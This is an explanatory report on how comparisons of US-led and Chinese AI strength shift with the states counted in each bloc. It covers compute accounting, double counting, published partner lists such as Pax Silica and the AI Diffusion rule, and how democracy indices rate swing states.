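# How comparisons of democratic and Chinese AI strength depend on which states are counted

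## What do these comparisons add up, and what does it mean to count a state?

Many analysts compare the United States and its partners with China in artificial intelligence (AI) by adding up each side's AI inputs, which are the chips, computing power, electricity, researchers, data and money that developers use to build and run AI. A bloc is a group of states whose AI inputs an analyst adds together. Its core members are the states that every comparison counts in it, at least the United States on one side and China on the other. A swing state is one that some published comparisons count in a bloc and others leave out, such as Taiwan, India or the United Arab Emirates.

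The totals depend on which states the analyst includes and, less visibly, on how the analyst decides which state a chip belongs to.

### The AI inputs

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organisation that collects data on AI. Nvidia, Google and others design the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that etch the finest features. Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced processes, 7 nanometres and below.

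Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations, as listed on its specification sheet, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions, about China's stock in particular, that rated speed may not reflect real-world performance. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in that stock. Errors in the unit may therefore distort one side's total more than the other's.

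Electricity runs the chips, each of which draws about 1,000 watts at full load. A whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone. Researchers design the models and training methods, and an analyst can count researchers by workplace or by nationality. Data are the text, images, code and recordings that models learn from. Money pays for the other inputs, and the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown spent 54% to 62% of their total on chips and computing time.

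Some analysts use a much longer list. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divide AI into eight layers, from critical raw materials to digital applications. They argue that the usual focus on chips, cloud and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, use 14 layers and 137 elements, including materials such as helium. A longer list counts contributions from more states, since a state with no large data centres may still refine metals or package chips.

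### Why analysts add states together

Goujon and colleagues base their argument on scale. China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, and strong demand lets firms cut costs, fund research and justify bigger plants. They argue that no single Western market can generate that much demand, so the United States and its partners have to pool both demand and production. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put more weight on what each partner contributes. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could combine its members' geography, power generation, capital markets and positions in the supply chain.

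A simple total fits the argument from scale better than the argument from complementary strengths, because a sum does not show which member supplies something that nobody else can. Both papers also recommend cooperation that governments have not yet organised. A bloc's total is what its members would have if they pooled their resources, and no single government controls that amount.

### What happens when a state joins, leaves or changes sides

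The simplest effect of membership is to change a bloc's total. If a state with 10 units of compute joins the bloc, the total rises by 10, and it falls by the same amount if the analyst removes that state from the count.

Adding or removing a state can also add or remove an essential production step. Chip supply, as Epoch AI puts it, "scales only as fast as the slowest link", so a bloc's output is the minimum across the steps, not the sum. Suppose a bloc can design 100 chips a year, fabricate 90 and supply memory for 80, so it can finish 80. A new member that can design another 50 leaves output unchanged, while losing the only member that fabricates chips cuts it to zero. The Netherlands is the obvious real case, because a bloc that includes it has the world's only maker of EUV machines, regardless of how much compute the country hosts. Leaving a state off a list does not stop it from trading,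 so the zero applies only if the supplier stops delivering, and an analyst who relies on it should give a reason to expect that.

The last possibility is that a state moves from one side to the other. Suppose bloc A leads bloc B, and a member of A holds *s* units. The lead shrinks by *s* when the state leaves A and by *s* again when it joins B, so the move changes the gap by twice the state's amount.

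From this follows a test for a lead change, a case in which adding, removing or moving states changes which side is ahead. Call the amounts that the two cores hold *A* and *B*, with *A* the larger, and the amounts of the swing states *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. Whatever the analyst decides, the final difference is *A* − *B*, plus the swing states placed with A, minus those placed with B. It is smallest when every swing state goes to B:

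*A* − *B* − (*s₁* + *s₂* + …)

This can fall below zero only if the swing states' combined amount exceeds the gap between the cores. Otherwise, how the swing states are assigned affects only the size of the lead. When the combined amount does exceed the gap, some assignment could change the leader, but it may be one that no sensible analyst would make.

Published totals often include the swing states already. If a bloc's published lead is *P*, removing a state from the bloc reverses the lead only if that state holds more than *P*, while moving it to the other side reverses the lead if it holds more than half of *P*. The test also assumes that the cores are fixed. An analyst who treats a large partner as a core member widens the gap and shrinks the pool of swing states, so the same data can pass the test under one definition of the core and fail it under another.

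### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the world has 200 units of compute. Core A holds 60, core B holds 45, swing state X holds 12 and swing state Y holds 8. States that nobody places in either bloc hold the remaining 75.

| Placement of X and Y | A | B | Difference | Ratio | Shares of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left out | 60 | 45 | +15 | 1.33 | 30% and 22.5% |
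| Both with A | 80 | 45 | +35 | 1.78 | 40% and 22.5% |
| Y with A, X left out | 68 | 45 | +23 | 1.51 | 34% and 22.5% |
| Y with A, X with B | 68 | 57 | +11 | 1.19 | 34% and 28.5% |
| Both with B | 60 | 65 | −5 | 0.92 | 30% and 32.5% |

X and Y together hold 20 units, more than the 15-unit gap between the cores, so together they can change which side leads, but neither can alone. If both are counted in A, A leads by 35. Leaving X out cuts that lead to 23, while moving X to B cuts it to 11. The move reduces the lead by twice as much because it takes X's 12 units from A and adds them to B.

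Difference, ratio and share always show the same side ahead, but they can give very different impressions of the margin. Ratios are unreliable when the smaller figure is small or incomplete. *Middle power AI agency*, a Brookings think-tank paper, says private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. If the missing funding came to another $12.4 billion, including it would halve the ratio but shrink the gap in dollars by less than 5%.

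A bloc's share of compute depends on the total it is measured against. In the example, B holds 22.5% of world compute whether or not X and Y join A. But B's share of the two blocs' combined compute falls from 43% to 36% when they join.

### Located, owned and used compute

So far each state has "held" an amount, which for compute can mean three things. Located compute counts for the state where the chips are, owned compute for the home state of the company that owns them, and used compute for the home state of the firm that runs its work on them.

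If a US cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of it to a Chinese firm, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. US export controls generally allowed such rentals, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, when Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in April 2026. Its smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, and its ownership figures for China also exclude cloud compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

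Each convention suits a different question. Location matters for electricity supply, physical security and the reach of local law. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts cloud compute by territory because a state that hosts compute is better placed to impose its rules on it. Ownership matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. Counting by use comes closest to showing who benefits from the chips, at least while the rental lasts.

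*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the location of data centres can diverge from the nationality of the companies that run them. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States to identify, where possible, who operates each one, which is close to ownership but not identical. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the paper uses as a proxy for compute. No operator could be found for 36% of the value, so the US share of the value with a known operator is about three-quarters. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and depend on what companies and governments chose to announce, with particular gaps for China. Even as a rough estimate, this means that counting all foreign data centres towards their host states credits those states with a great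 deal of capacity that US firms run.

Richardson and colleagues do not conclude that the US government controls these sites. The host state, the operator's home state and the users' home state may all make legal claims over the same data centre, and whose claim prevails depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements.

There is less data on who uses AI hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, sort large AI systems by country of location and warn that location does not necessarily determine who uses them, since many are available through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers, all American. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both owned very little of the hardware. Counting by user instead of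 owner does not change a bloc's total when both are American. The choice between counting by host, owner or user changes a comparison between blocs only where the three belong to different blocs, or where one of them is a swing state.

### Counting the same chips twice

Any of the three conventions, if the analyst applies it to every state, counts each chip once. Trouble starts when the figures for different states come from different kinds of source. The imaginary data centre in Malaysia then produces these results, in H100-equivalents:

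| How the analyst counts | United States | Malaysia | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state by location | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Every state by ownership | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Every state by use | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| United States by ownership, the others by location | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| United States by location, the others by ownership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

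If Malaysia and the United States belong to the same bloc, the fourth method overstates that bloc's total by 100,000 units. The last method omits the data centre.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report in the same paragraph that Google holds roughly a quarter of global AI computing power and that the United States hosts around 75% of the high-performance part. The first figure measures compute by owner and the second by location, so adding them would count Google's American data centres twice and wrongly suggest that the two shares make up the whole world's supply.

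Trade records can also lead to double counting. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which treats the mismatch as consistent with smuggling. An analyst who relied on each country's own records could count about $3.2 billion of servers in both countries' totals.

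Membership lists can overlap too. Germany, France and Italy belong to both the G7 and the European Union, so adding a G7 total to an EU total counts all three twice.

Liu and Turobov separate the supply-chain positions a state holds through companies headquartered there from those it holds through production on its territory. Switzerland has nine through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. When a state holds the same position both ways, they count it once. Adding states together requires another rule, because a single factory can give a position both to the state where its owner is headquartered and to the state where it is located, but a bloc containing both states has only one factory.

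## Which states have published comparisons put on each side?

Analysts list partners to measure something or to recommend a coalition, while governments do it to decide who may buy chips or whom to invite to sign a document. No two of the lists below match. Four of them name all their members, and only eight states are on all four: Australia, Finland, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is nearly always the only state on the other side.

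### Lists drawn by analysts

Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine gave an early list in their Foreign Affairs essay *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), which proposed that twelve democracies coordinate technology policy through a standing forum, the T-12. The twelve were Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cohen and Fontaine wanted liberal democracies with strong technology sectors, and they counted telecommunications in Finland and Sweden and start-ups in India and Israel as strengths. They left out Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. The essay appeared two years before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China.

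Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group use a much larger group of 37 states, which they call the G7+. It includes the G7, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel, but not India, Singapore or the Gulf states. They define the group in a footnote, which describes it only as "the US and its partners".

Goujon and colleagues' wider argument, that the West needs a market on China's scale, may explain why they include Mexico, but not why they leave out India, which is the world's most populous country and would add more potential demand than most of the 37. They don't assign the remaining states to China either. They describe contested markets in which American and Chinese suppliers compete for customers, and so treat a country such as India more as a market to be won than as a member of either side.

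Phillips-Robins and colleagues use "free world" in the subtitle of their Carnegie paper to mean a coalition of democracies, but their introduction does not list its members. Their financial model of a data centre covers ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose these countries to represent a range of players in the building race, so they are not a list of the coalition's members. The UAE is not a democracy, yet it ranks with the United States at the top of the model's list of places to build. They also discuss the Gulf states as competitors for investment, separately from "traditional U.S. allies" such as Italy and South Korea.

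They draw the line at democracy because they expect the countries hosting the data centres to shape who controls AI and what values it contains. An analyst who accepts that reason has to judge each candidate state's political system, which Rhodium's looser word "partners" does not require.

The Critical Technology Tracker, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think-tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research in each technology. It also combines countries, largely using groupings that already exist, such as the European Union and AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because governments drew up these groupings years earlier, nobody can accuse ASPI of choosing the members to suit a result. But governments formed them for other purposes. AUKUS began with submarines and does not include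 Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, so its total is a poor guide to what the United States and its partners could do together in chips.

In *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), Boston Consulting Group (BCG) scores the United States, China and a selection of middle powers separately and does not combine them into blocs, although it treats the EU as a single region. It uses 19 variables under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. On most variables, the leading country gets a score of 1 and the others get a proportional fraction of it. BCG does not adjust for population or the size of the economy, because it regards competition to supply AI as largely a matter of scale.

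In their text, however, Lang and colleagues place some of the middle powers. Japan, through SoftBank's investments in American AI companies, "is buying a seat at America's table". The UAE is expanding its compute through projects linked to the United States. India is big enough to avoid choosing a side for now. It works with the United States on infrastructure, the EU on governance and the UAE on compute, and has some contact with China through forums such as BRICS. Lang and colleagues also suggest that Europe could become an alternative for countries that want neither the American nor the Chinese set of technologies. On that reading, counting the EU in an American bloc assumes a choice that European governments have not yet made.

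Adding up BCG's scores would not produce a bloc total. The two variables in the energy score are electricity prices and waiting times for a grid connection, which countries cannot pool as they can researchers or data centre capacity. The compute score already reflects the US government's view of who counts as a partner, because half of it measures access to advanced AI chips. Countries that face no formal barriers score 1 on this measure, and those under tighter export controls score 0.75 or 0.5.

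### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion rule) sorted the world into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Eighteen partners could buy them with few restrictions: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. States under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. All others, including India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, were in the middle tier and faced caps on their total imports.

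The department looked for governments with measures to stop chips being diverted, and for economies whose firms would use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. These criteria required more than close ties with the United States, and Israel, one of its closest security partners, did not make the top tier. The rule also split the EU's single market, placing ten member states in the top tier and 17, including Poland, in the middle tier.

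The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so it no longer reflects current policy. It remains the best example of a partner list with financial consequences, and its list was shorter than most of those that carry no obligations.

### How Pax Silica grew

Pax Silica, the State Department's grouping on AI and chip supply chains, is the list that has changed most. Seven states signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think-tank, instead lists nine founders, including the Netherlands and the UAE, with Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)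 as guests. The Netherlands and the UAE took part in the first discussions, but Fortune (2025) reported that they had not signed.

| Month | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
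| May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

The Netherlands had taken part since December 2025 as a non-signing partner, and it signed in June. The total of 25 matches the August count in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think-tank. Some later tallies also include Paraguay and Portugal, which would make 27, but other accounts do not list either country among the June signatories.

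The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* states a loose criterion for choosing partners. Its signatories promise to seek "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices" and to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text mentions neither democracy nor China, but it does mention overcapacity and dumping, complaints that Western governments usually direct at Beijing. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission gave similar reasons for joining: stronger supply chains, better coordination among trusted allies and partners, and new opportunities for European business.

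Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, gave Fortune more specific reasons for including some of the states. Japan and South Korea are central to advanced chip manufacturing, Australia matters for critical minerals, the United Kingdom brings influence over standards and intelligence ties, and Israel brings AI and defence technology. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) was more sceptical. It argued that Singapore and Israel may be leaders in AI but neither holds a significant chokepoint in the supply chain, while Canada and the EU were missing at the time. CEPA called for a clear definition of who qualifies as a partner and why. Six months later, after many more signatures, the declaration still has no such definition. It is hard to identify a criterion that Kazakhstan and El Salvador meet and Canada does not, other than having agreed to sign.

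### Did 35 states join in June 2026?

They did not. The second Pax Silica summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, produced two sets of signatures, and some reports merged them.

The State Department published both lists on 26 June, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) records. One named nearly three dozen countries that had signed a new statement on AI policy. The other named the ten newcomers to Pax Silica itself. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, give the exact figures: the United States and 34 other countries signed the AI statement, while Pax Silica reached 24 signatories. (On the summit's first day the department had announced nine new parties, the number in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).)

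Signatories agree to different things in each document. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they support joint research, light regulation that favours innovation, and cross-border investment in data centres and AI companies. The text does not make them members of Pax Silica.

Signing the Pax Silica statement is different from joining the alliance. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that Bahrain signed without having been admitted, but it also puts the membership at 35, and these claims contradict each other. According to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), 35 was also the number of countries and regions represented at the meeting.

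### What a signature adds to the count

Even with the correct figure of 25 signatories, it is unclear how many states an analyst should add up, because one signatory is the EU. If the EU's signature commits only its own institutions, Pax Silica has 24 member states, six of which are also in the EU: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. If it brings in all 27 EU members, the number rises to 45, with France and Ireland among the states added.

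Taiwan has never signed the declaration, but it endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement at the June summit, as Tanner and colleagues note. It probably did so separately because the United States does not formally recognise it as a state. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think-tank ORF America, Bean describes the group as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF counts only signatories. Because Taiwan is important to the supply chain, Bean's method makes more sense for a comparison of chip production, as long as the analyst states that Taiwan is included.

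Canada attended the launch as a guest but has not signed. More than a dozen other countries attended in June as affiliates. Bean reports that the grouping has been criticized for leaving out Canada and Mexico, both of which Rhodium includes in its G7+.

In November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They are the first ten signatories of Pax Silica, made up of the seven founders and the three states that joined in January and February. Neither the Netherlands nor any other EU member signed the declaration. The AI Diffusion rule addressed the same problem,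 but less than two years earlier it had placed five of the ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) in its middle tier.

### The lists side by side

In the table, "yes" means the state is in the US-led group. The last column shows whether each list groups Russia with China.

| List | Taiwan | India | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Singapore | Israel | EU | Russia with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
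| Cohen and Fontaine's T-12 (2020) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 members | No |
| ASPI's AUKUS grouping | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Diffusion rule, top tier (January 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | No | 10 members | Same bottom tier |
| Pax Silica founders (December 2025) | Guest | No | No | Yes | Yes | Guest | No |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues (June 2026) | No roster | Modelled | UAE modelled | No roster | No roster | 3 members modelled | No roster |
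| Lang and colleagues (June 2026) | No bloc | No bloc | No bloc | No bloc | No bloc | No bloc | No bloc |
| Goujon and colleagues' G7+ (August 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | All 27 | No |
| Pax Silica signatories (August 2026) | Separate statement | Yes | UAE only | Yes | Yes | EU and 6 members | No |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | No | Yes | UAE only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The count of eight covers the states that appear on all four complete rosters, which are the T-12, the top tier of the AI Diffusion rule (with the United States itself added), the G7+ and the Pax Silica signatories of August 2026. Canada and France are also on the first three. Canada is not counted because it has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, and neither is France unless the EU's signature covers its members. If the San Francisco Declaration counts as a fifth roster, only Australia, Japan,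 South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States are on all five.

This agreed core is politically safe, but it leaves out key parts of the chip industry because it includes neither Taiwan, where TSMC is based, nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Taiwan is missing from two of the lists, and the Netherlands is missing only from the oldest.

No roster includes both Taiwan and India as full members. The T-12 and Pax Silica include India, while the G7+ and the top tier of the Diffusion rule include Taiwan. An analyst can find a published group with both only by counting Taiwan on the basis of its separate statement, as Bean does. An author who credits the democracies with both Taiwan's factories and India's engineers is therefore combining lists, and should explain why.

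Saudi Arabia is on none of the lists. The UAE and Singapore are on government lists from Pax Silica onwards, but on none of the analysts' lists. Israel is on three of the four complete lists, all except the one used to decide who could buy chips.

The newest lists agree no more closely than the older ones. Goujon and colleagues published the G7+ in August 2026, when Pax Silica already had 25 signatories, and they did not adopt the Pax Silica grouping. If the EU's signature brings in all its members, the two groups have 34 states in common. On that count, the G7+ has three other members (Canada, Mexico and Taiwan) and Pax Silica has eleven, including India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. An analyst writing that month could have defended either group as "the US and its partners".

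### Who is counted with China

Most of these documents count no partners on China's side. Goujon and colleagues compare 37 states with China alone. Lang and colleagues compare China with the United States, one state on each side. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of "authoritarian powers", but the rival building programme they discuss is China's.

The AI Diffusion rule comes closest to an exception because it put Russia in the same tier as China. That tier grouped states to which the United States would not sell, whether or not they would share chips or researchers with one another. Treating it as a Chinese bloc would also mean including every other state under a US arms embargo.

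The World AI Cooperation Organization may be a Chinese counterpart to Pax Silica. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Signing does not oblige a country to put its compute at Beijing's disposal, but the Pax Silica declaration does not oblige its signatories to pool anything either. An analyst who adds states to the American total because they signed the declaration should therefore add signatories of the Shanghai agreement to the Chinese total. This would put Singapore and Kazakhstan on both sides, because they belong to both organisations.

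Grouping states by trade ties would produce a different list. Lang and colleagues report that China is now the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, about 50% more than in 2015, and that it built, financed or operates over a third of Africa's commercial ports. They expect some of these countries to find a Chinese set of AI technologies the easiest to adopt. As customers, those countries would add to China's market but not necessarily to its AI inputs. The G7+ comparison leaves out China's likely customers, but they should count for something if demand is part of the case for a large Western bloc, as it is for Rhodium.

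## Which states pass a test of democracy, of alliance or of alignment?

An analyst can also start from a rule and count the states that meet it. Published comparisons describe America's partners as democracies, allies or aligned with Washington, and each description implies a different rule. Eight states show how far these rules diverge: Taiwan, India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Hungary. Hungary has the lowest rating of any EU member on two of the three main democracy indices, so testing it shows whether a democratic bloc can include the whole EU.

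### How the democracy indices work

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and measures over 600 attributes of democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers fair elections, the right to vote and freedom of expression and association. The liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties and the power of courts and legislatures to check the executive.

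*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to sort countries into four types. Liberal democracies have free and fair elections and strong checks on government, while electoral democracies have such elections but weaker checks. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough. Closed autocracies do not choose their executive in multiparty elections.

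Freedom House, an American non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, as The Wire explains. Its analysts, outside advisers and staff settle the scores by consensus, according to bne IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*. Freedom House rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free using a weighted scale, not the total alone. For example, Albania and Bhutan both have 69 points in its *Countries and Territories*, but only Bhutan is rated Free.

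EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of The Economist Group, scores countries on electoral process, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Countries scoring above 8 out of 10 are full democracies, those between 6 and 8 flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 hybrid regimes and the rest authoritarian, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*. Because participation counts, a country can move up without holding fairer elections. Romania regained flawed-democracy status because of voter turnout, although EIU had earlier questioned the fairness of its electoral process.

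| State | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.70, liberal democracy | 93, Free | 15th, full democracy |
| United States | 0.57, electoral democracy | 81, Free | 7.65 (34th), flawed democracy |
| Israel | 0.59, electoral democracy | 73, Free | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | 0.32, electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | 0.26, electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | 6.96 (47th), flawed democracy |
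| Singapore | 0.36, electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | 68th, flawed democracy |
| Qatar | 0.09, closed autocracy | 25, Not Free | Authoritarian |
| UAE | 0.08, closed autocracy | 18, Not Free | Authoritarian |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05, closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | Authoritarian |

The ranks for Taiwan and Singapore come from BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). EIU rated Hungary a flawed democracy in its previous edition, and Hungary is not among the seven countries that changed category. All the ratings describe 2025, before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026.

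### Why the indices disagree about India

Taiwan, Israel and the United States pass on all three indices, and the Gulf monarchies fail. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points, the same as China. The indices differ on Hungary, India and Singapore, which EIU classes as flawed democracies and V-Dem as autocracies. Freedom House rates them "Partly Free", a milder verdict than V-Dem's because it measures freedom rather than democracy as such.

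The indices differ most on India, which EIU ranks 13 places below the United States and V-Dem ranks 54 places below. V-Dem also ranks India below Singapore, while the other two indices rank it above.

The indexes differ on India partly because they count free speech in different places. Freedom House counts it under civil liberties, where India has 31 of 60 points and the United States has 49. For political rights, India has 31 of 40 points, one fewer than the United States. V-Dem includes freedom of expression and association in its electoral score, so pressure on journalists or civil society groups lowers that score, which is 0.38 for India. EIU lowered India's score by 0.33 points in 2025, citing concerns about electoral violence and uneven law enforcement, but India still scored almost a point above the hybrid regimes.

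V-Dem has classified India as an electoral autocracy for several years. According to The Wire, India's rating went from an uncertain electoral democracy in 2015 to an uncertain electoral autocracy in 2017 and a confirmed one by 2019. The Indian magazine Open objects to the label in *Assembly Elections 2026*, arguing that V-Dem forces countries into rigid categories. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators partly agree. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, they call the cutoffs between regime types arbitrary because the underlying scores are continuous.

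That objection would help a country close to a breakpoint more than it helps India. No state that V-Dem classed as a democracy in 2025 had an electoral score below 0.50. Lowering the line to 0.38 to admit India would also admit Singapore at 0.43, Hungary at 0.42 and Mexico at 0.47. An analyst who relies on V-Dem therefore cannot count India as a democracy and exclude Singapore as undemocratic. EIU's categories do not separate the two either. A line at 60 on Freedom House's scale would separate them, but Freedom House does not draw one there.

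Singapore's problem is its elections. On the liberal part of V-Dem's index it scores 0.77, slightly above the United States at 0.75.

A state's rating also depends on which territory it covers. V-Dem and Freedom House rate the West Bank and Gaza separately from Israel, and Freedom House also rates Indian Kashmir separately from India, giving it 38 points. An analyst who thinks governments should answer for all the territory they control would rate Israel and India lower.

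### When a core member's rating falls

Every list in the previous section includes the United States, whose democracy ratings are falling. Its score on V-Dem's liberal index dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The V-Dem steering committee notes that this was about three times the second-largest fall anywhere. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, though they mark it as close enough to the threshold that it could still be one.

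The other two indices show a smaller decline. EIU lowered its US score by 0.2 points and still classes the country as a flawed democracy, as it has since 2016. Freedom House lowered its US score by three points and still rates the country Free, but the score is the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

A bloc limited to liberal democracies, as V-Dem classifies them, would now exclude the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Israel. Without the United States, its largest member, the bloc would no longer be useful for a comparison with China, so an analyst must either accept electoral democracies or exempt the United States from the rule. The exemption is reasonable if the purpose is to measure America and its partners, but "democratic" then describes only the partners. An analyst who excludes Israel, which scores 0.59, for falling short of liberal democracy cannot keep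 the United States, which scores 0.57, on the same standard.

The United States is not close to failing even the looser standard. Its electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025, and would drop below 0.50 only with a third further fall of that size. On EIU's scale, the country would need more than eight further years like 2025 to reach the hybrid category. V-Dem's figure may move sooner, because its experts reassess most election indicators only in election years. Staffan Lindberg, the report's editor, said in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* that the rating would fall further if those indicators declined with the 2026 midterms.

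### Treaty allies and other partners

"Ally" can mean a state that the United States has promised by treaty to help defend, or one to which it has only given a title. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one NATO member counts as an attack on all, though each member decides what action is necessary. Separate treaties cover Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, and the Rio Treaty of 1947 covers much of Latin America. Hungary, a NATO member, is the only one of the eight states with such a treaty.

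US law allows the president to designate a country a major non-NATO ally. The status makes it easier for the country to buy American weapons, borrow equipment and join defence research, but it does not commit the United States to defend it. Israel has had the status since 1987 and Qatar since 2022, and President Trump announced it for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Japan and Australia have both the status and defence treaties with the United States, so the status alone does not show whether the United States has a duty to defend a country.

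Qatar has an American defence commitment but not a treaty. In an executive order of October 2025, the United States declared that it would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. The Senate has not ratified that promise, and a later president could revoke it. India and the UAE are "major defense partners" of the United States, and Singapore hosts American ships and aircraft under bilateral agreements, but none of the three has an American defence commitment.

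A strict treaty rule would also shrink Rhodium's G7+. America has defence treaties with 29 of its 36 partners in that group. The other seven are Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta, Israel, Mexico and Taiwan.

### Taiwan's disputed statehood

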